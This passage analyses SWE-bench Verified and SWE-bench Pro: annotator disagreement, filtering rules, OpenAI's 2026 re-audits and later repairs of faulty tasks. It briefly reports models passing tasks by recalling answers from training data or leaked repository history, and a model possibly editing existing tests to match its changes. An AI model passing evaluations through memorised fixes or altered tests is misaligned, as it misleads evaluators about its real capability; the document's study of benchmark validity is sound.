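The calculation assumes that GPT-4o did equally well on the 1,699 tasks and on all 2,294, which is reasonable because OpenAI drew the sample at random. It also assumes that the 39 or so tasks that passed screening but were left out of the 500 were as hard as those included. They were probably a little easier, because none should have come from the longest bands, but 39 tasks can barely change the result. The weakest assumption is that the two scores are comparable, because each comes from a single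 run and there is doubt about the grading software. If the score on Verified were up to four points higher or lower, the estimate would lie between 6% and 10%.

A rate of 8% is about a quarter of GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified. In the simplest case, each removed task was either impossible or sound, and GPT-4o solved the sound ones as often as those in Verified. About 24% of the removed tasks, or some 280, would then have been sound. The rough formula for a score, (1 − *u*) × *p*, also suggests that some removed tasks were sound. With *p* at 33.2% and a score of 16%, *u* is 52%, so about half of SWE-bench would have been impossible, while OpenAI removed 68%.

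The number of sound tasks may have been higher than 280, because the removed tasks were longer on average and GPT-4o would have solved fewer of them even if nothing was wrong with them. If it solved the sound ones at only half the rate it solved Verified tasks, about 48% of the removed tasks were sound.

There are also reasons to think it was lower. GPT-4o may have remembered some of the original fixes from its training, and weak tests may have accepted some incorrect fixes. A flagged task also isn't always impossible, because a solver that happens to choose the project developers' approach can pass even an overly specific test. GPT-4o could have solved 8% of the removed tasks this way even if all of them were unfair to some solvers.

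The estimate therefore can't show how many sound tasks OpenAI lost, but it makes it unlikely that nearly all the removed tasks were impossible. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it acknowledged that its rule would wrongly remove more tasks and called the filtering "likely to be overzealous". It accepted this to gain more confidence in the remaining tasks.

Losing some sound tasks in order to remove faulty ones was reasonable for OpenAI's purpose, because a faulty task lowers the score of every capable model, while losing a sound one only makes the benchmark smaller. The loss matters more if the missing tasks differ from the rest, as they did here. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could do software engineering without help. Long tasks are the best test of that, but the filter kept 45 of about 377.

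OpenAI published the ratings for all 1,699 tasks along with the benchmark, so anyone who thinks the rule is too strict can apply a different one, such as removing a task only if two annotators flagged it.

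## How far the annotators disagreed

Requiring two objections instead of one to remove a task would change the benchmark only if the three annotators often disagreed. OpenAI reported the share of tasks with at least one objection, but not how many annotators objected to each. Researchers who later worked with the individual ratings found a lot of disagreement.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two annotators give the same verdict. This can mislead when most tasks are sound, because two people who approve almost everything without reading it will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

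α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the share of rating pairs that differ within the same task. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if all the ratings were randomly reassigned to tasks. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than random reassignment would give, and a negative alpha means the annotators agreed less than that.

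Suppose three annotators judge ten tasks. All three call six tasks sound and one task faulty. They split on the other three, with one "faulty" vote on two of them and two on the third. Each task has three pairs of annotators, and in a split task two of those pairs disagree. So 6 of the 30 pairs disagree, or 0.20. Of the 30 votes, 7 are "faulty" and 23 are "sound", so two votes drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 7 × 23 / (30 × 29), or 0.37. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.37 = 0.46, although 80% of the pairs agree.

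Now suppose all three call seven tasks sound, and each of the other three tasks gets a single "faulty" vote. Again 80% of the pairs agree. But only 3 of the 30 votes are "faulty", so two random votes would differ 19% of the time, and alpha is −0.07. No two annotators agree that any task is faulty, and a filter for faulty tasks depends on that agreement.

Alpha can be misleadingly low when one verdict is rare, as the second example shows. Bhatia and colleagues, who developed the labelling tool SPICE, chose alpha partly because they believed it avoids this problem, which also affects similar measures. The problem matters for the ratings of the issue texts, because severe labels were much rarer there than for the tests.

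### Agreement in OpenAI's ratings

Bhatia and colleagues used OpenAI's published ratings to calculate an alpha of 0.41 for the tests. They give an alpha of 0.24 for the issue texts in their introduction but 0.21 in a later section, and don't explain the difference. Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below about two thirds. Bhatia and colleagues give this minimum as 0.64, 0.66 and 0.67 in different places, but the alphas for OpenAI's ratings are well below all three.

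*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* collects the annotators' unanimous verdicts in a dataset. Including the tasks that the Zhejiang researchers dropped during cleaning, all three annotators agreed on the issue text in about 1,110 of the 1,699 tasks and on the tests in 981. The annotators therefore split on 35% of the texts and 42% of the tests.

The three annotators were unanimous more often about the texts (65%) than about the tests (58%), yet alpha is lower for the texts because most of their labels were favourable. Assigning the same labels at random would still produce unanimity on about 55% of the texts, compared with 28% of the tests. Actual agreement was therefore about 10 percentage points above chance for the texts and 30 for the tests.

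Despite their disagreements, the annotators agreed on severe labels more often than they would have by chance. If the labels had been assigned at random, about 10 task specifications and 100 sets of tests would have received three severe labels. The actual numbers were 61 and 321.

Neither paper reports how many tasks had two severe labels out of three, but their combined figures allow an estimate. Subtracting the tasks with unanimous verdicts leaves 589 split tasks for the texts and 718 for the tests. If more of these split tasks had two severe labels rather than one, the total number of severe labels and alpha would both be higher.

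| Annotators who gave a severe label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 | 660 |
| One | about 400 to 460 | about 340 to 440 |
| Two | about 130 to 190 | about 280 to 380 |
| All three | 61 | 321 |

The middle rows were calculated, not counted from OpenAI's file. The calculation assumes that Bhatia and colleagues computed alpha on the same division into severe and not severe, as they did for their own labels. The figures for the tests pass one check. With 718 split tasks, alpha must be between 0.36 and 0.43 however the splits divide, and the alpha for the tests is 0.41.

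At least one annotator flagged about 650 issue texts. Around two thirds of these were flagged by only one annotator, and only 61 by all three. Annotators agreed more often about flagged tests, with at least two objecting in about 600 to 700 of the roughly 1,040 tasks.

### Three ways to read the same ratings

If OpenAI had required two severe labels instead of one to reject a task, about 190 to 250 tasks would have been rejected for their text and 600 to 700 for their tests. Ignoring the question about other major problems, between 750 and 1,100 tasks would have remained, depending on how much the two groups overlap. OpenAI's actual rule left about 539. The number under a two-label rule would probably be near the top of the range, because most tasks with flagged text also had flagged tests.

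Later researchers combined the annotators' labels differently. Bhatia and colleagues checked their tool against the majority verdict, while the Zhejiang researchers used only unanimous verdicts. If a task has one severe label for its tests, OpenAI therefore counts it as faulty, Bhatia and colleagues count it as sound, and the Zhejiang researchers leave it out of their dataset's section on tests.

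Aggarwal and Hu required more evidence to count tests as known to be fair than to count them as known to be too strict. Agreement among three annotators was enough to show that tests were too strict. For fair tests, at least 90% of the 30 best public submissions from AI systems also had to solve the task, and their patches had to share, on average, no more than half of their changed lines. This extra check is sensible because annotators who miss a fault give the same ratings as they would if there were none.

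OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a moderator to settle disagreements between annotators, although Bhatia and colleagues believe there was one. The shares of tasks that OpenAI reported as flagged match the individual labels almost exactly, and they would have been lower if a moderator had overruled single objections. A moderator would have made the disagreement matter less by reviewing each split and dismissing the weaker objections.

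### What a single objection costs

How well OpenAI's rule worked depends on how often annotators missed real faults and how often they flagged sound tasks. If each annotator missed half the faults and wrongly flagged 15% of sound tasks, three independent annotators would miss 12.5% of the faults (0.5³) and discard 39% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.85³). Six would miss only 1.6% of the faults but discard 62% of the sound tasks.

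The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how often annotators misjudged the tests. If each task's tests are either fair or too strict, and annotators err independently, the numbers in the table fit best when each annotator catches about 77% of the strict tests and wrongly flags about 14% of the fair ones. Because Bhatia and colleagues rounded alpha to two decimal places, the first figure could be from 73% to 82% and the second from 10% to 17%.

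On these assumptions, about 40% of the tasks had tests that were too strict, compared with the 61% that OpenAI flagged. Roughly a third of the tasks with flagged tests would have been fair, although rounding means the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. Quite different evidence, GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench and Verified, suggests that between 24% and 48% of the removed tasks were sound. The similarity of the two estimates is encouraging, but it doesn't prove them right, because both oversimplify by treating tasks as either good or bad.

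The same error rates suggest how much the result depended on who reviewed each task. If each annotator wrongly flags 14% of fair tests, at least one of three new annotators would object to the tests in about a third of the tasks that the first three had approved. OpenAI could therefore have repeated the process with equally good annotators and ended up with a noticeably different set of 500 tasks.

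A similar calculation for the issue texts isn't much use, because the result depends on which of the two published alphas is right. Each annotator would have caught about 54% of the vague texts with an alpha of 0.24, or 69% with an alpha of 0.21.

### Faults that all three missed

If annotators erred independently, the calculation for the tests implies that all three would have approved overly strict tests in only about eight of the 1,699 tasks, or 16 at most. The Zhejiang researchers' review of the ratings suggests a much larger number.

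Two of the researchers read every task on which the annotators had been unanimous and looked for two kinds of mistake. The first was approving a test that required an exact error message the issue text didn't give. The second was considering an issue text clear when key information was available only through an external link. OpenAI had warned annotators about both in its instructions. The researchers removed tasks with either mistake, along with any on which the two couldn't agree.

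The researchers removed 148 (22%) of the about 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had approved. They removed only 34 (3%) of the about 1,049 tasks whose issue texts all three had approved. They chose not to correct the labels, because a new label would have contradicted the annotators' written explanations.

Even if half of the 148 removals were mistaken, the annotators would have missed several times as many strict tests as the model predicts. One likely reason is hindsight, since they had seen the reference fix. Another is that they were working developers, who often write tests that compare error messages. A fourth annotator with the same background would probably have approved many of these tests too.

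Alpha measures only whether annotators agree, so it can't reveal this kind of mistake. When all three overlook the same fault, their agreement raises alpha. Shared oversights also distort the estimated error rates, because a faulty task that nobody flags looks sound. The annotators probably caught fewer than 77% of the strict tests.

The two researchers agreed with each other much more than OpenAI's annotators had. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.928 for their decisions about what to remove. Their job was easier because they were checking for two specific patterns they had defined together. It is much easier to agree on whether an issue text contains a certain error message than on whether a test would reject some reasonable solution. If OpenAI had asked about error messages in a separate question, its annotators might have missed fewer of them.

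### Were the removed ratings wrong?

The paper illustrates each kind of mistake with one task, and both examples are open to dispute.

The example for tests comes from Django. According to the issue text, when a user gives bad arguments to certain subcommands, Django prints a raw stack trace (a listing of the function calls that led to the error) instead of a readable usage message, because it doesn't pass some settings on to the subcommands. The test gives the word "twelve" to a subcommand that expects a number and checks for an exact message ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". The issue text doesn't contain this message, so the researchers consider the test too strict.

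However, this is the standard message from `argparse`, the Python library that Django uses to read commands. A fix that passes on the missing settings, as the issue text suggests, should produce it automatically, so the three annotators who approved this test were probably right. By contrast, a developer has to write the text of a deprecation warning like the one in django-15869.

The example for issue texts is matplotlib-25859. A user complains that `Figure.add_axes`, a function in the plotting library Matplotlib, accepts meaningless extra arguments, and shows a screenshot of code that passes it `False, 1`. The researchers argue that a model can't open the link to the screenshot and so can't understand what these values refer to. But OpenAI had at some point told its annotators to assume that embedded images would be visible, so the annotators may have been following instructions. The issue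 text also names the function and proposes finding out whether the extra arguments have any effect, then either documenting or deprecating them.

These two examples show that a rule such as "the test checks a message that isn't in the issue text" is easy to apply consistently but can still give the wrong answer. Whether the requirement is unfair depends on where the message comes from, and finding that out takes some knowledge of the code. Two examples can't show how many of the 148 removals were justified.

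All three annotators approved the tests for every task in Verified, so all 500 tasks come from the group of about 660. If the 148 doubtful tasks were spread evenly through that group, about 110 of them would be in Verified.

### When other teams tried the same method

Bhatia and colleagues labelled by hand 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a larger collection built in the style of SWE-bench. All seven annotators had at least three years' experience as professional developers. They spent a week reading OpenAI's ratings and explanations, and met daily to settle conflicts and refine their guidelines. They also had summaries of each project, written by a language model. The labelling took another seven weeks.

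Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue texts and from −0.01 to 0.39 for the tests. It never reached the minimum of 0.67, even though the annotators met at least once a week to discuss disagreements. They agreed about as well as OpenAI's annotators or somewhat better on the texts, and no better on the tests. With only about 120 tasks a week, some of the week-to-week variation must be due to chance.

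They draw two lessons, which have different remedies. One is that clarity and good testing are matters of opinion, as other researchers have found for code quality in general. If so, more training won't help much, and a benchmark's makers should expect disagreement and decide how to handle it. The other is that annotators don't know the projects well enough, in which case the remedy is to hire people who do.

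The weekly figures somewhat support the second explanation. Agreement on the tests was unusually high in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a data-checking library that the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the fourth week, when they worked on SQLGlot, a tool for translating between database languages that none of them knew well. But the earlier discussions may also have led the team to shared opinions about pydantic, which would have raised agreement even if those opinions were wrong.

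*Multi-SWE-bench* provides a second comparison, with tasks in seven other programming languages. Two annotators labelled each task separately, then reviewed each other's work and agreed on a final label. A team of 14 engineers wrote reference answers and required the annotators for each language to match at least 80% of them.

The Zhejiang researchers also used the separate ratings from this project. Their counts imply that the two annotators agreed about the issue text in 2,043 of 2,456 tasks and about the tests in 2,123. This corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.20 to 0.26 for the issue text and 0.64 to 0.71 for the tests. These are ranges because it is unclear whether some 70 tasks with other serious problems had full ratings.

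Agreement on the texts was close to OpenAI's, although the annotators, projects and languages were all different. This suggests that clarity is generally hard to judge consistently, but vague texts were also rare, which lowers alpha. Agreement on the tests was much higher than OpenAI's, possibly because the annotators could ask for guidance in discussion channels while they worked, so their ratings may not have been fully independent.

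These annotators agreed more often but still made shared mistakes. When the Zhejiang researchers applied the same checks to these ratings, they removed 384 (23%) of the about 1,665 tasks whose tests both annotators had approved, almost the same share as for OpenAI's ratings.

### Why the removal rates differ so much

*Multi-SWE-bench* kept 1,632 of its 2,456 tasks. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026), which also followed OpenAI's example, collected tasks from mobile apps and kept 407 of 541. Both projects removed a much smaller share than OpenAI did. The table also includes the average length of the reference fixes, as reported by Fakorede and colleagues.

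| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Annotators per task | If annotators disagreed | Tasks removed | Average fix in remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,699 | 3 | The worst label counted | 68% | 14 lines |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2,456 | 2 | They agreed on a final label | 34% | 163 lines |
| MobileDev-Bench | 541 | 2 | They discussed it | 25% | 335 lines |

OpenAI's annotators objected most often to tasks with long fixes. MobileDev-Bench has by far the longest fixes, so it should have lost the most tasks if the tasks alone determined how many were removed, but it lost the fewest. The difference in removals therefore doesn't show that the original SWE-bench tasks were two or three times as likely to be faulty.

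Much of the difference comes from how the projects handled disagreements. In the other two projects, an annotator who objected had to persuade a colleague, whereas OpenAI acted on every objection. If OpenAI had required two of the three annotators to object, it would have rejected about 35% to 41% of the tasks for their tests and 11% to 15% for their texts. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, the final labels ruled out 28% of the rated tasks for their tests and 5% for their texts. These figures still differ, but by much less than 68% and 34%.

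The annotators may also have applied different standards. Fakorede and colleagues excluded tasks only if the issue was "severely underspecified" or the tests didn't match it, and their annotators may have required worse flaws for exclusion than OpenAI's annotators did for a label of 2. The projects also come from different fields, with different habits in writing issues and tests. *Multi-SWE-bench* ran each project's full set of tests and discarded tasks with abnormal results before annotation, so its annotators may never have seen some faulty tasks.

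Discussion can correct a careless objection, but it also lets a confident annotator talk a colleague out of a good one. Often only one annotator notices an unusual problem, and OpenAI's rule guaranteed that this person's objection would count.

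## Expert re-audits of the tasks that passed

None of the 500 tasks in Verified had a severe label or a report of another major problem, because OpenAI had removed every task that did. In February 2026, however, it announced that many of the 500 were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which software engineers examined tasks that a strong model often failed.

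OpenAI began the review because progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models lacked the skill to solve the remaining tasks, or the tasks were unfair.

### The tasks that o3 failed

OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. The announcement doesn't define "consistently", so the group may include tasks that o3 solved in some runs and tasks that it never solved.

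At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks. Whenever one of them reported a fault, another team checked it. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly specific tests, which OpenAI calls "narrow" | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

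OpenAI published only the percentages, but they convert to whole numbers of tasks. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, also gives the figures 49 and 26.

OpenAI describes the 59.4% in two ways. Its summary says that these tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. Later, it says that faults in the tests, the issue text or both make the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. The breakdown clearly supports the first description only for the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, which are 54.3% of the group. The second description is more cautious, because someone may still solve an extremely difficult task. Latent Space makes a stronger claim than OpenAI, that more than 60% of the remaining problems are unsolvable.

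### Why the rate for the whole benchmark is different

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. Unfair tests are one cause of failure, so they should be more common among these tasks than among the other 362, which the audit didn't cover. If the engineers were right about all 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty.

Some of those 362 are probably faulty too, because a solver can pass an overly specific test by happening to choose the same name or wording as the project's developers. If 5% of them were faulty, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20% of the benchmark; if 10% were, it would be about 118, or 24%. These rates are illustrative, but broader reviews suggest similar totals. The Zhejiang researchers' check for demands missing from the issue text suggested about 110 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu ran a panel of language models on all 500 tasks, and it flagged 23%.

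Choosing tasks that o3 did not solve consistently also makes weak tests hard to find. Weak tests make a task easier, so o3 was more likely to solve it consistently.

OpenAI could have dealt with both problems by mixing in some of the tasks that o3 did solve, without telling the engineers which were which. This would have provided a rate for the rest of the benchmark and shown how often engineers find fault with any task they are asked to examine. The 2024 ratings suggested that each annotator wrongly flagged about 14% of fair tests. At that rate, with six reviewers per task, at least one would object to about 60% of the fair ones (1 − 0.86⁶). The figure of 82 tasks therefore depends heavily on how well the second team checked the objections, and OpenAI doesn't report how many the team rejected.

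### A function name that appears only in the tests

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint, which checks Python code, includes a tool called `pyreverse` that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that `pyreverse` ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type of value a variable should hold. The user gave an example in which the code marks the variable `a` as a string, and asked for the diagram to show this.

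The project's developers solved the problem partly by adding a new function, `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import it by name from a particular file, but the issue text mentions neither the name nor the need for a new function. If the function is missing, Python raises an `ImportError` before running any tests in that test file, so a solver can make the diagrams show the right types and still fail.

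The name isn't completely arbitrary, since "annotation" is Python's term for a type hint. A solver might choose it by chance, but would also have to put the function in the same file as the developers did.

Jimenez and colleagues' automatic filter should have caught this fault. `get_annotation` didn't exist before the reference fix, so importing it should have caused the kind of error the filter searched for. It isn't clear why the filter kept the task.

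### Tests for three issues, text from one

The example of a wide test, sympy-18199, concerns a SymPy function called `nthroot_mod`. Given three numbers *a*, *n* and *p*, the function is meant to find whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, *x* = 0 is a solution whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*, but the function doesn't return it. In the user's example, *a* is 17 × 17, *n* is 5 and *p* is 17. Both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 leave a remainder of 0, so the function should include 0 in its answer.

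A solver could fix this by adding a check for multiples of *p*. However, the pull request closed three issues, and the task includes the text of only one. According to the pull request, the function also gained support for composite moduli (values of *p* that aren't prime).

Composite moduli need considerably more mathematics. For example, the usual way to find numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15 is to split 15 into 3 and 5, solve the problem for each, and combine the results, which gives 1, 4, 11 and 14. A complaint about a missing zero does not include this requirement. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

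This case is clearer than Brand and Denain's example of negative hours and minutes, because few developers would add support for composite moduli without being asked.

### Why three annotators approved such tasks

Both tasks are in Verified, so no annotator can have rated their tests 2 or 3. This is surprising for pylint-4551, because OpenAI had warned annotators in its instructions that tests most often went wrong by relying on a name missing from the issue text.

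The annotators may have paid more attention to what the tests check than to what they import. A line at the top of the test file imports `get_annotation` along with other functions, and such lines are easy to skip. An annotator who had just read the reference fix would also already know the function, and might not notice that the user had never mentioned it.

For sympy-18199, the annotators had to keep the three issues apart. They first looked at the pull request, whose description lists all three and matches the tests well. An annotator would notice the problem only by comparing the tests with the shorter issue text and ignoring the rest of the pull request.

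Watkins gives another reason in the Latent Space interview. She says it is much easier to find a fault by comparing the tests with a very capable system's best attempt than by thinking about them in the abstract. She believes the 2026 reviewers could see the models' solutions, but she isn't certain. In 2024, models' attempts would have been less useful, because even GPT-4o with a good scaffold solved only a third of Verified, and most failed patches were probably just wrong.

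*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from a related benchmark. In one audit, a language model compared each task's text with its tests and reference fix. In another, a language model examined failed attempts by strong systems to see whether the system or the task was at fault. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

Seeing a model's patch can also mislead reviewers. A polished patch may look reasonable even if it misunderstands the issue, and a reviewer who knows that a leading model failed may be inclined to blame the test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 2026 reviewers judged each task before they saw any of the models' attempts.

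Glaese says in the same interview that three reviews per task were necessary in 2024 and that "maybe we should have done more". However, more reviewers wouldn't have helped much with faults that all the annotators tended to overlook.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%

In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI's announcement, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified, or 25 to 50 tasks, were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these for unclear issue texts and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid.

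They applied that rate to all the unsolved tasks and estimated an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. They got 10% by also assuming the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved. Even the higher figure includes no errors from tasks that three or more submissions had solved.

Brand and Denain intended their strict standard to produce an upper bound, yet OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks exceed their higher figure by 32.

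The teams differed mainly in how often they found a fault, since they considered similar numbers of tasks. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, it takes about 143 tasks to produce 50 faulty ones, and OpenAI audited 138. Brand and Denain read only 40 tasks, so chance could have moved their rate to anywhere between about 20% and 50%, but OpenAI's 59.4% is still higher. OpenAI had at least six engineers read each task, which probably explains much of the gap, either because they noticed more real faults or because they raised more objections that the second review team accepted.

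Brand and Denain gave two reasons for thinking that the error rate was low. The first was that the projects' maintainers had approved every fix. But maintainers decide whether a change is good for their project, not whether a stranger could work out what the tests require from the issue text. They had also approved the fixes for the roughly 1,160 tasks that OpenAI removed. The second was the review by three annotators, which is better evidence, although the quality of that review was in question.

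Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but doesn't explain the label on its SWE-bench Verified page, which still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%. The label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Epoch AI accepts OpenAI's higher figure.

According to the same page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs internet access. Neither audit counted this problem. Other developers have also left out tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 results covered only 477. At least one system had solved 11 of the 16 in the SWE-bench team's own runs, so most of them can work in the right environment. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out the 16 has a negligible effect on scores.

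Epoch AI also tells models not to change the tests, because the original tests will be used for grading. It explains that a model might otherwise rename a function, update the existing tests to match, and fail with code that is conceptually correct. This makes some strict tests fairer by warning models to keep existing names, but it doesn't help with pylint-4551, where the name is new.

### Scores above the supposed limit

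If all 82 tasks were impossible, no system could score more than 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, but scores have since risen far above 83.6%. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% on 1 September 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 96.2%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, so it failed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty, it passed the other 67. The ones it passed can't be literally impossible, so there must be some way to meet requirements that the issue text doesn't state.

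OpenAI's explanation is that the models have been exposed to the answers. It had already found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One example is django-14725, whose tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and it did first appear in Django 4.1. OpenAI concludes that the model had information from Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version.

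This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 relied on memory for django-14725. Knowing the later version of Django was enough, so the model didn't need to have memorised the benchmark or even the fix. A developer who had the same issue text but didn't know what the project later decided would have had to guess.

The evidence is weaker for the other tasks among the 31, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reasoning for them. It reports in general terms that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the issue text for certain tasks, but it doesn't say how many. It also says models are more likely to succeed on tasks they saw in training, but gives no figures for the difference.

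A model could also pass a test judged unfair without remembering the fix. If it knows a project's conventions well, it may guess the right name, and more capable models should do this more often. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, in which case a good solver could pass them fairly. A system might find the fix in the files it is given. Dan and colleagues note that the copies of the repositories supplied with SWE-bench once contained later changes to the code, including the fix. Epoch AI deletes that later history and blocks internet access in its own runs.

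A high score doesn't prove that the tests are fair or that the models cheated. On the Vals AI leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% with the same scaffold, a gain of 102 tasks. The scores alone don't show how much of that gain came from better programming, better guesses or better memory. Glaese said the benchmark had begun to measure how well a system guesses the name of a specific function.

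Memorization also affects the audit. If o3 had memorized the name a task required, it could have passed an unfair test in every run, and the engineers would never have reviewed the task. The true number of faulty tasks would then be higher than 82. Someone could test this by adding the missing details to the issue texts and rerunning older models, which should now pass if they had failed because they lacked those details.

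### The response from SWE-bench's creators

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, commented on Hacker News in April 2026 about OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%", a score an Anthropic model had reached, but that anyone below that number still had room to improve. He added that all benchmarks eventually saturate and pointed to newer ones from his team.

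Other commenters objected that he hadn't responded to OpenAI's main complaints, which were that the tests reject correct solutions and that models have memorised the answers. One noted that a score above 93% was higher than should be possible given the audit's findings. Another defended the benchmark, arguing that Anthropic had shown convincingly how to account for memorisation and that the scores were still useful for models that weren't over-optimised for the benchmark.

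Press didn't explain why 93.9% should be the limit, and Claude Opus 5 later exceeded it. According to Latent Space, the creators had earlier put the ceiling between 87% and 95%. That would leave 25 to 65 tasks that no fair solver could pass, compared with the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty. The two sides therefore agreed that a perfect score was unrealistic but differed over how many tasks were at fault.

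The creators don't seem to have released a corrected set of tasks. The SWE-bench website describes general fixes to the evaluation software and clearer prompts for models. Epoch AI says the team has also repaired many tasks that didn't run properly. The pylint-4551 task requires a function called `get_annotation`, and none of these changes would give solvers that name.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

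In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. The 731 public tasks in Pro come from 11 projects in several programming languages, and many need changes to more than one file. Verified gives only the original issue text, but for Pro, people also wrote a list of requirements for each task and described any new functions the tests would use. If Verified's problems came only from brief issue texts or from mistakes by its 93 annotators, Pro should have had far fewer problems.

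One critic disagreed with the recommendation the next day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Tests that barely checked the requested feature were a common problem. In one task, from the project flipt, a correct solution would fail the tests. The project had an operator that should be true when a value is not on a list, but its developers had accidentally made it do the opposite, and the tests contained the same mistake. They expected "false" for the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4.

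OpenAI published its own audit of Pro in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways:

- Investigating agents, built on OpenAI's coding system Codex, ran the tests and studied each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This method found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
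- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of Pro is broken. This procedure was better than the February one because the filter covered all 731 tasks instead of only those that one model failed. The engineers also had to form an opinion from the text, the tests and the reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis or any model's attempt, which made them less likely to repeat the filter's conclusions.

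The engineers still knew they were reviewing suspicious tasks, and they judged 87% of them broken. Nobody in this audit checked the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the 30% doesn't include any faults the filter missed.

OpenAI's figures of 30% for Pro and 16.4% for Verified are not directly comparable, because it looked for faults across all of Pro but in only 138 of Verified's tasks, and it counted weak tests as a separate fault in Pro. Aggarwal and Hu provide a fairer comparison because their panel used the same method on both benchmarks. It flagged 35% of Pro and 23% of Verified for overly strict tests.

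OpenAI also renamed its categories between the two audits. It explains in a footnote that it now uses "underspecified prompts" for what it had called wide tests. Both terms describe the same mismatch between the issue text and the tests. In sympy-18199, for example, one could say that the tests cover too much or that the issue text leaves out two of the three problems. Either adding the missing text or deleting the extra tests would make the task fair, but adding the text would also make it harder.

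OpenAI attributes the faults in SWE-bench Pro to its use of tests that developers wrote to confirm one particular change. Verified uses the same kind of tests, so better annotators could reduce the number of unfair ones but would have to catch them one at a time. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

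### What happened when Pro was repaired

In October 2026 Dan and colleagues released a corrected version of Pro with 642 tasks. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which created Pro. They repaired 391 of the original tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This doesn't mean that 66% of the tasks were unfair, because the main correction to 228 of the repaired tasks was to the grading software or the environment. Some of those changes only stopped the software from running unrelated tests.

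The most relevant group is the 141 tasks (19%) whose tests required something the instructions never stated. Another 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests. Dan and colleagues repaired most of the 141 by briefly stating the missing value, order or name in the instructions. They discarded tasks whose tests checked how the developers happened to write the fix, because stating that in the instructions would have given away the solution.

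They also used a check that OpenAI hadn't required for Verified. After one engineer corrected the instructions, another who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text. They accepted the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This avoids the problem of hindsight and tests whether the instructions are sufficient instead of relying on someone's judgment. But doing it for a whole benchmark would take a lot of work, since the review of 200 flagged tasks alone took 23 engineers 404 hours.

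One example is a task from the security scanner vuls, in which the program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, the test expects the application's folder name without ".app", so "Sample.app" should become "Sample". The original instructions didn't mention removing the ending, and all the systems Dan and colleagues had tried failed the task. Once the instructions included this requirement, all five systems in their comparison passed.

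They report results for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repairs, every system had failed 18 of them. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15. This is more direct evidence than an engineer's opinion that a test is unfair, because the instructions changed while the hidden tests stayed the same. However, some of the systems were different after the repairs, and the grading software had improved, so the repairs may not explain every new success.

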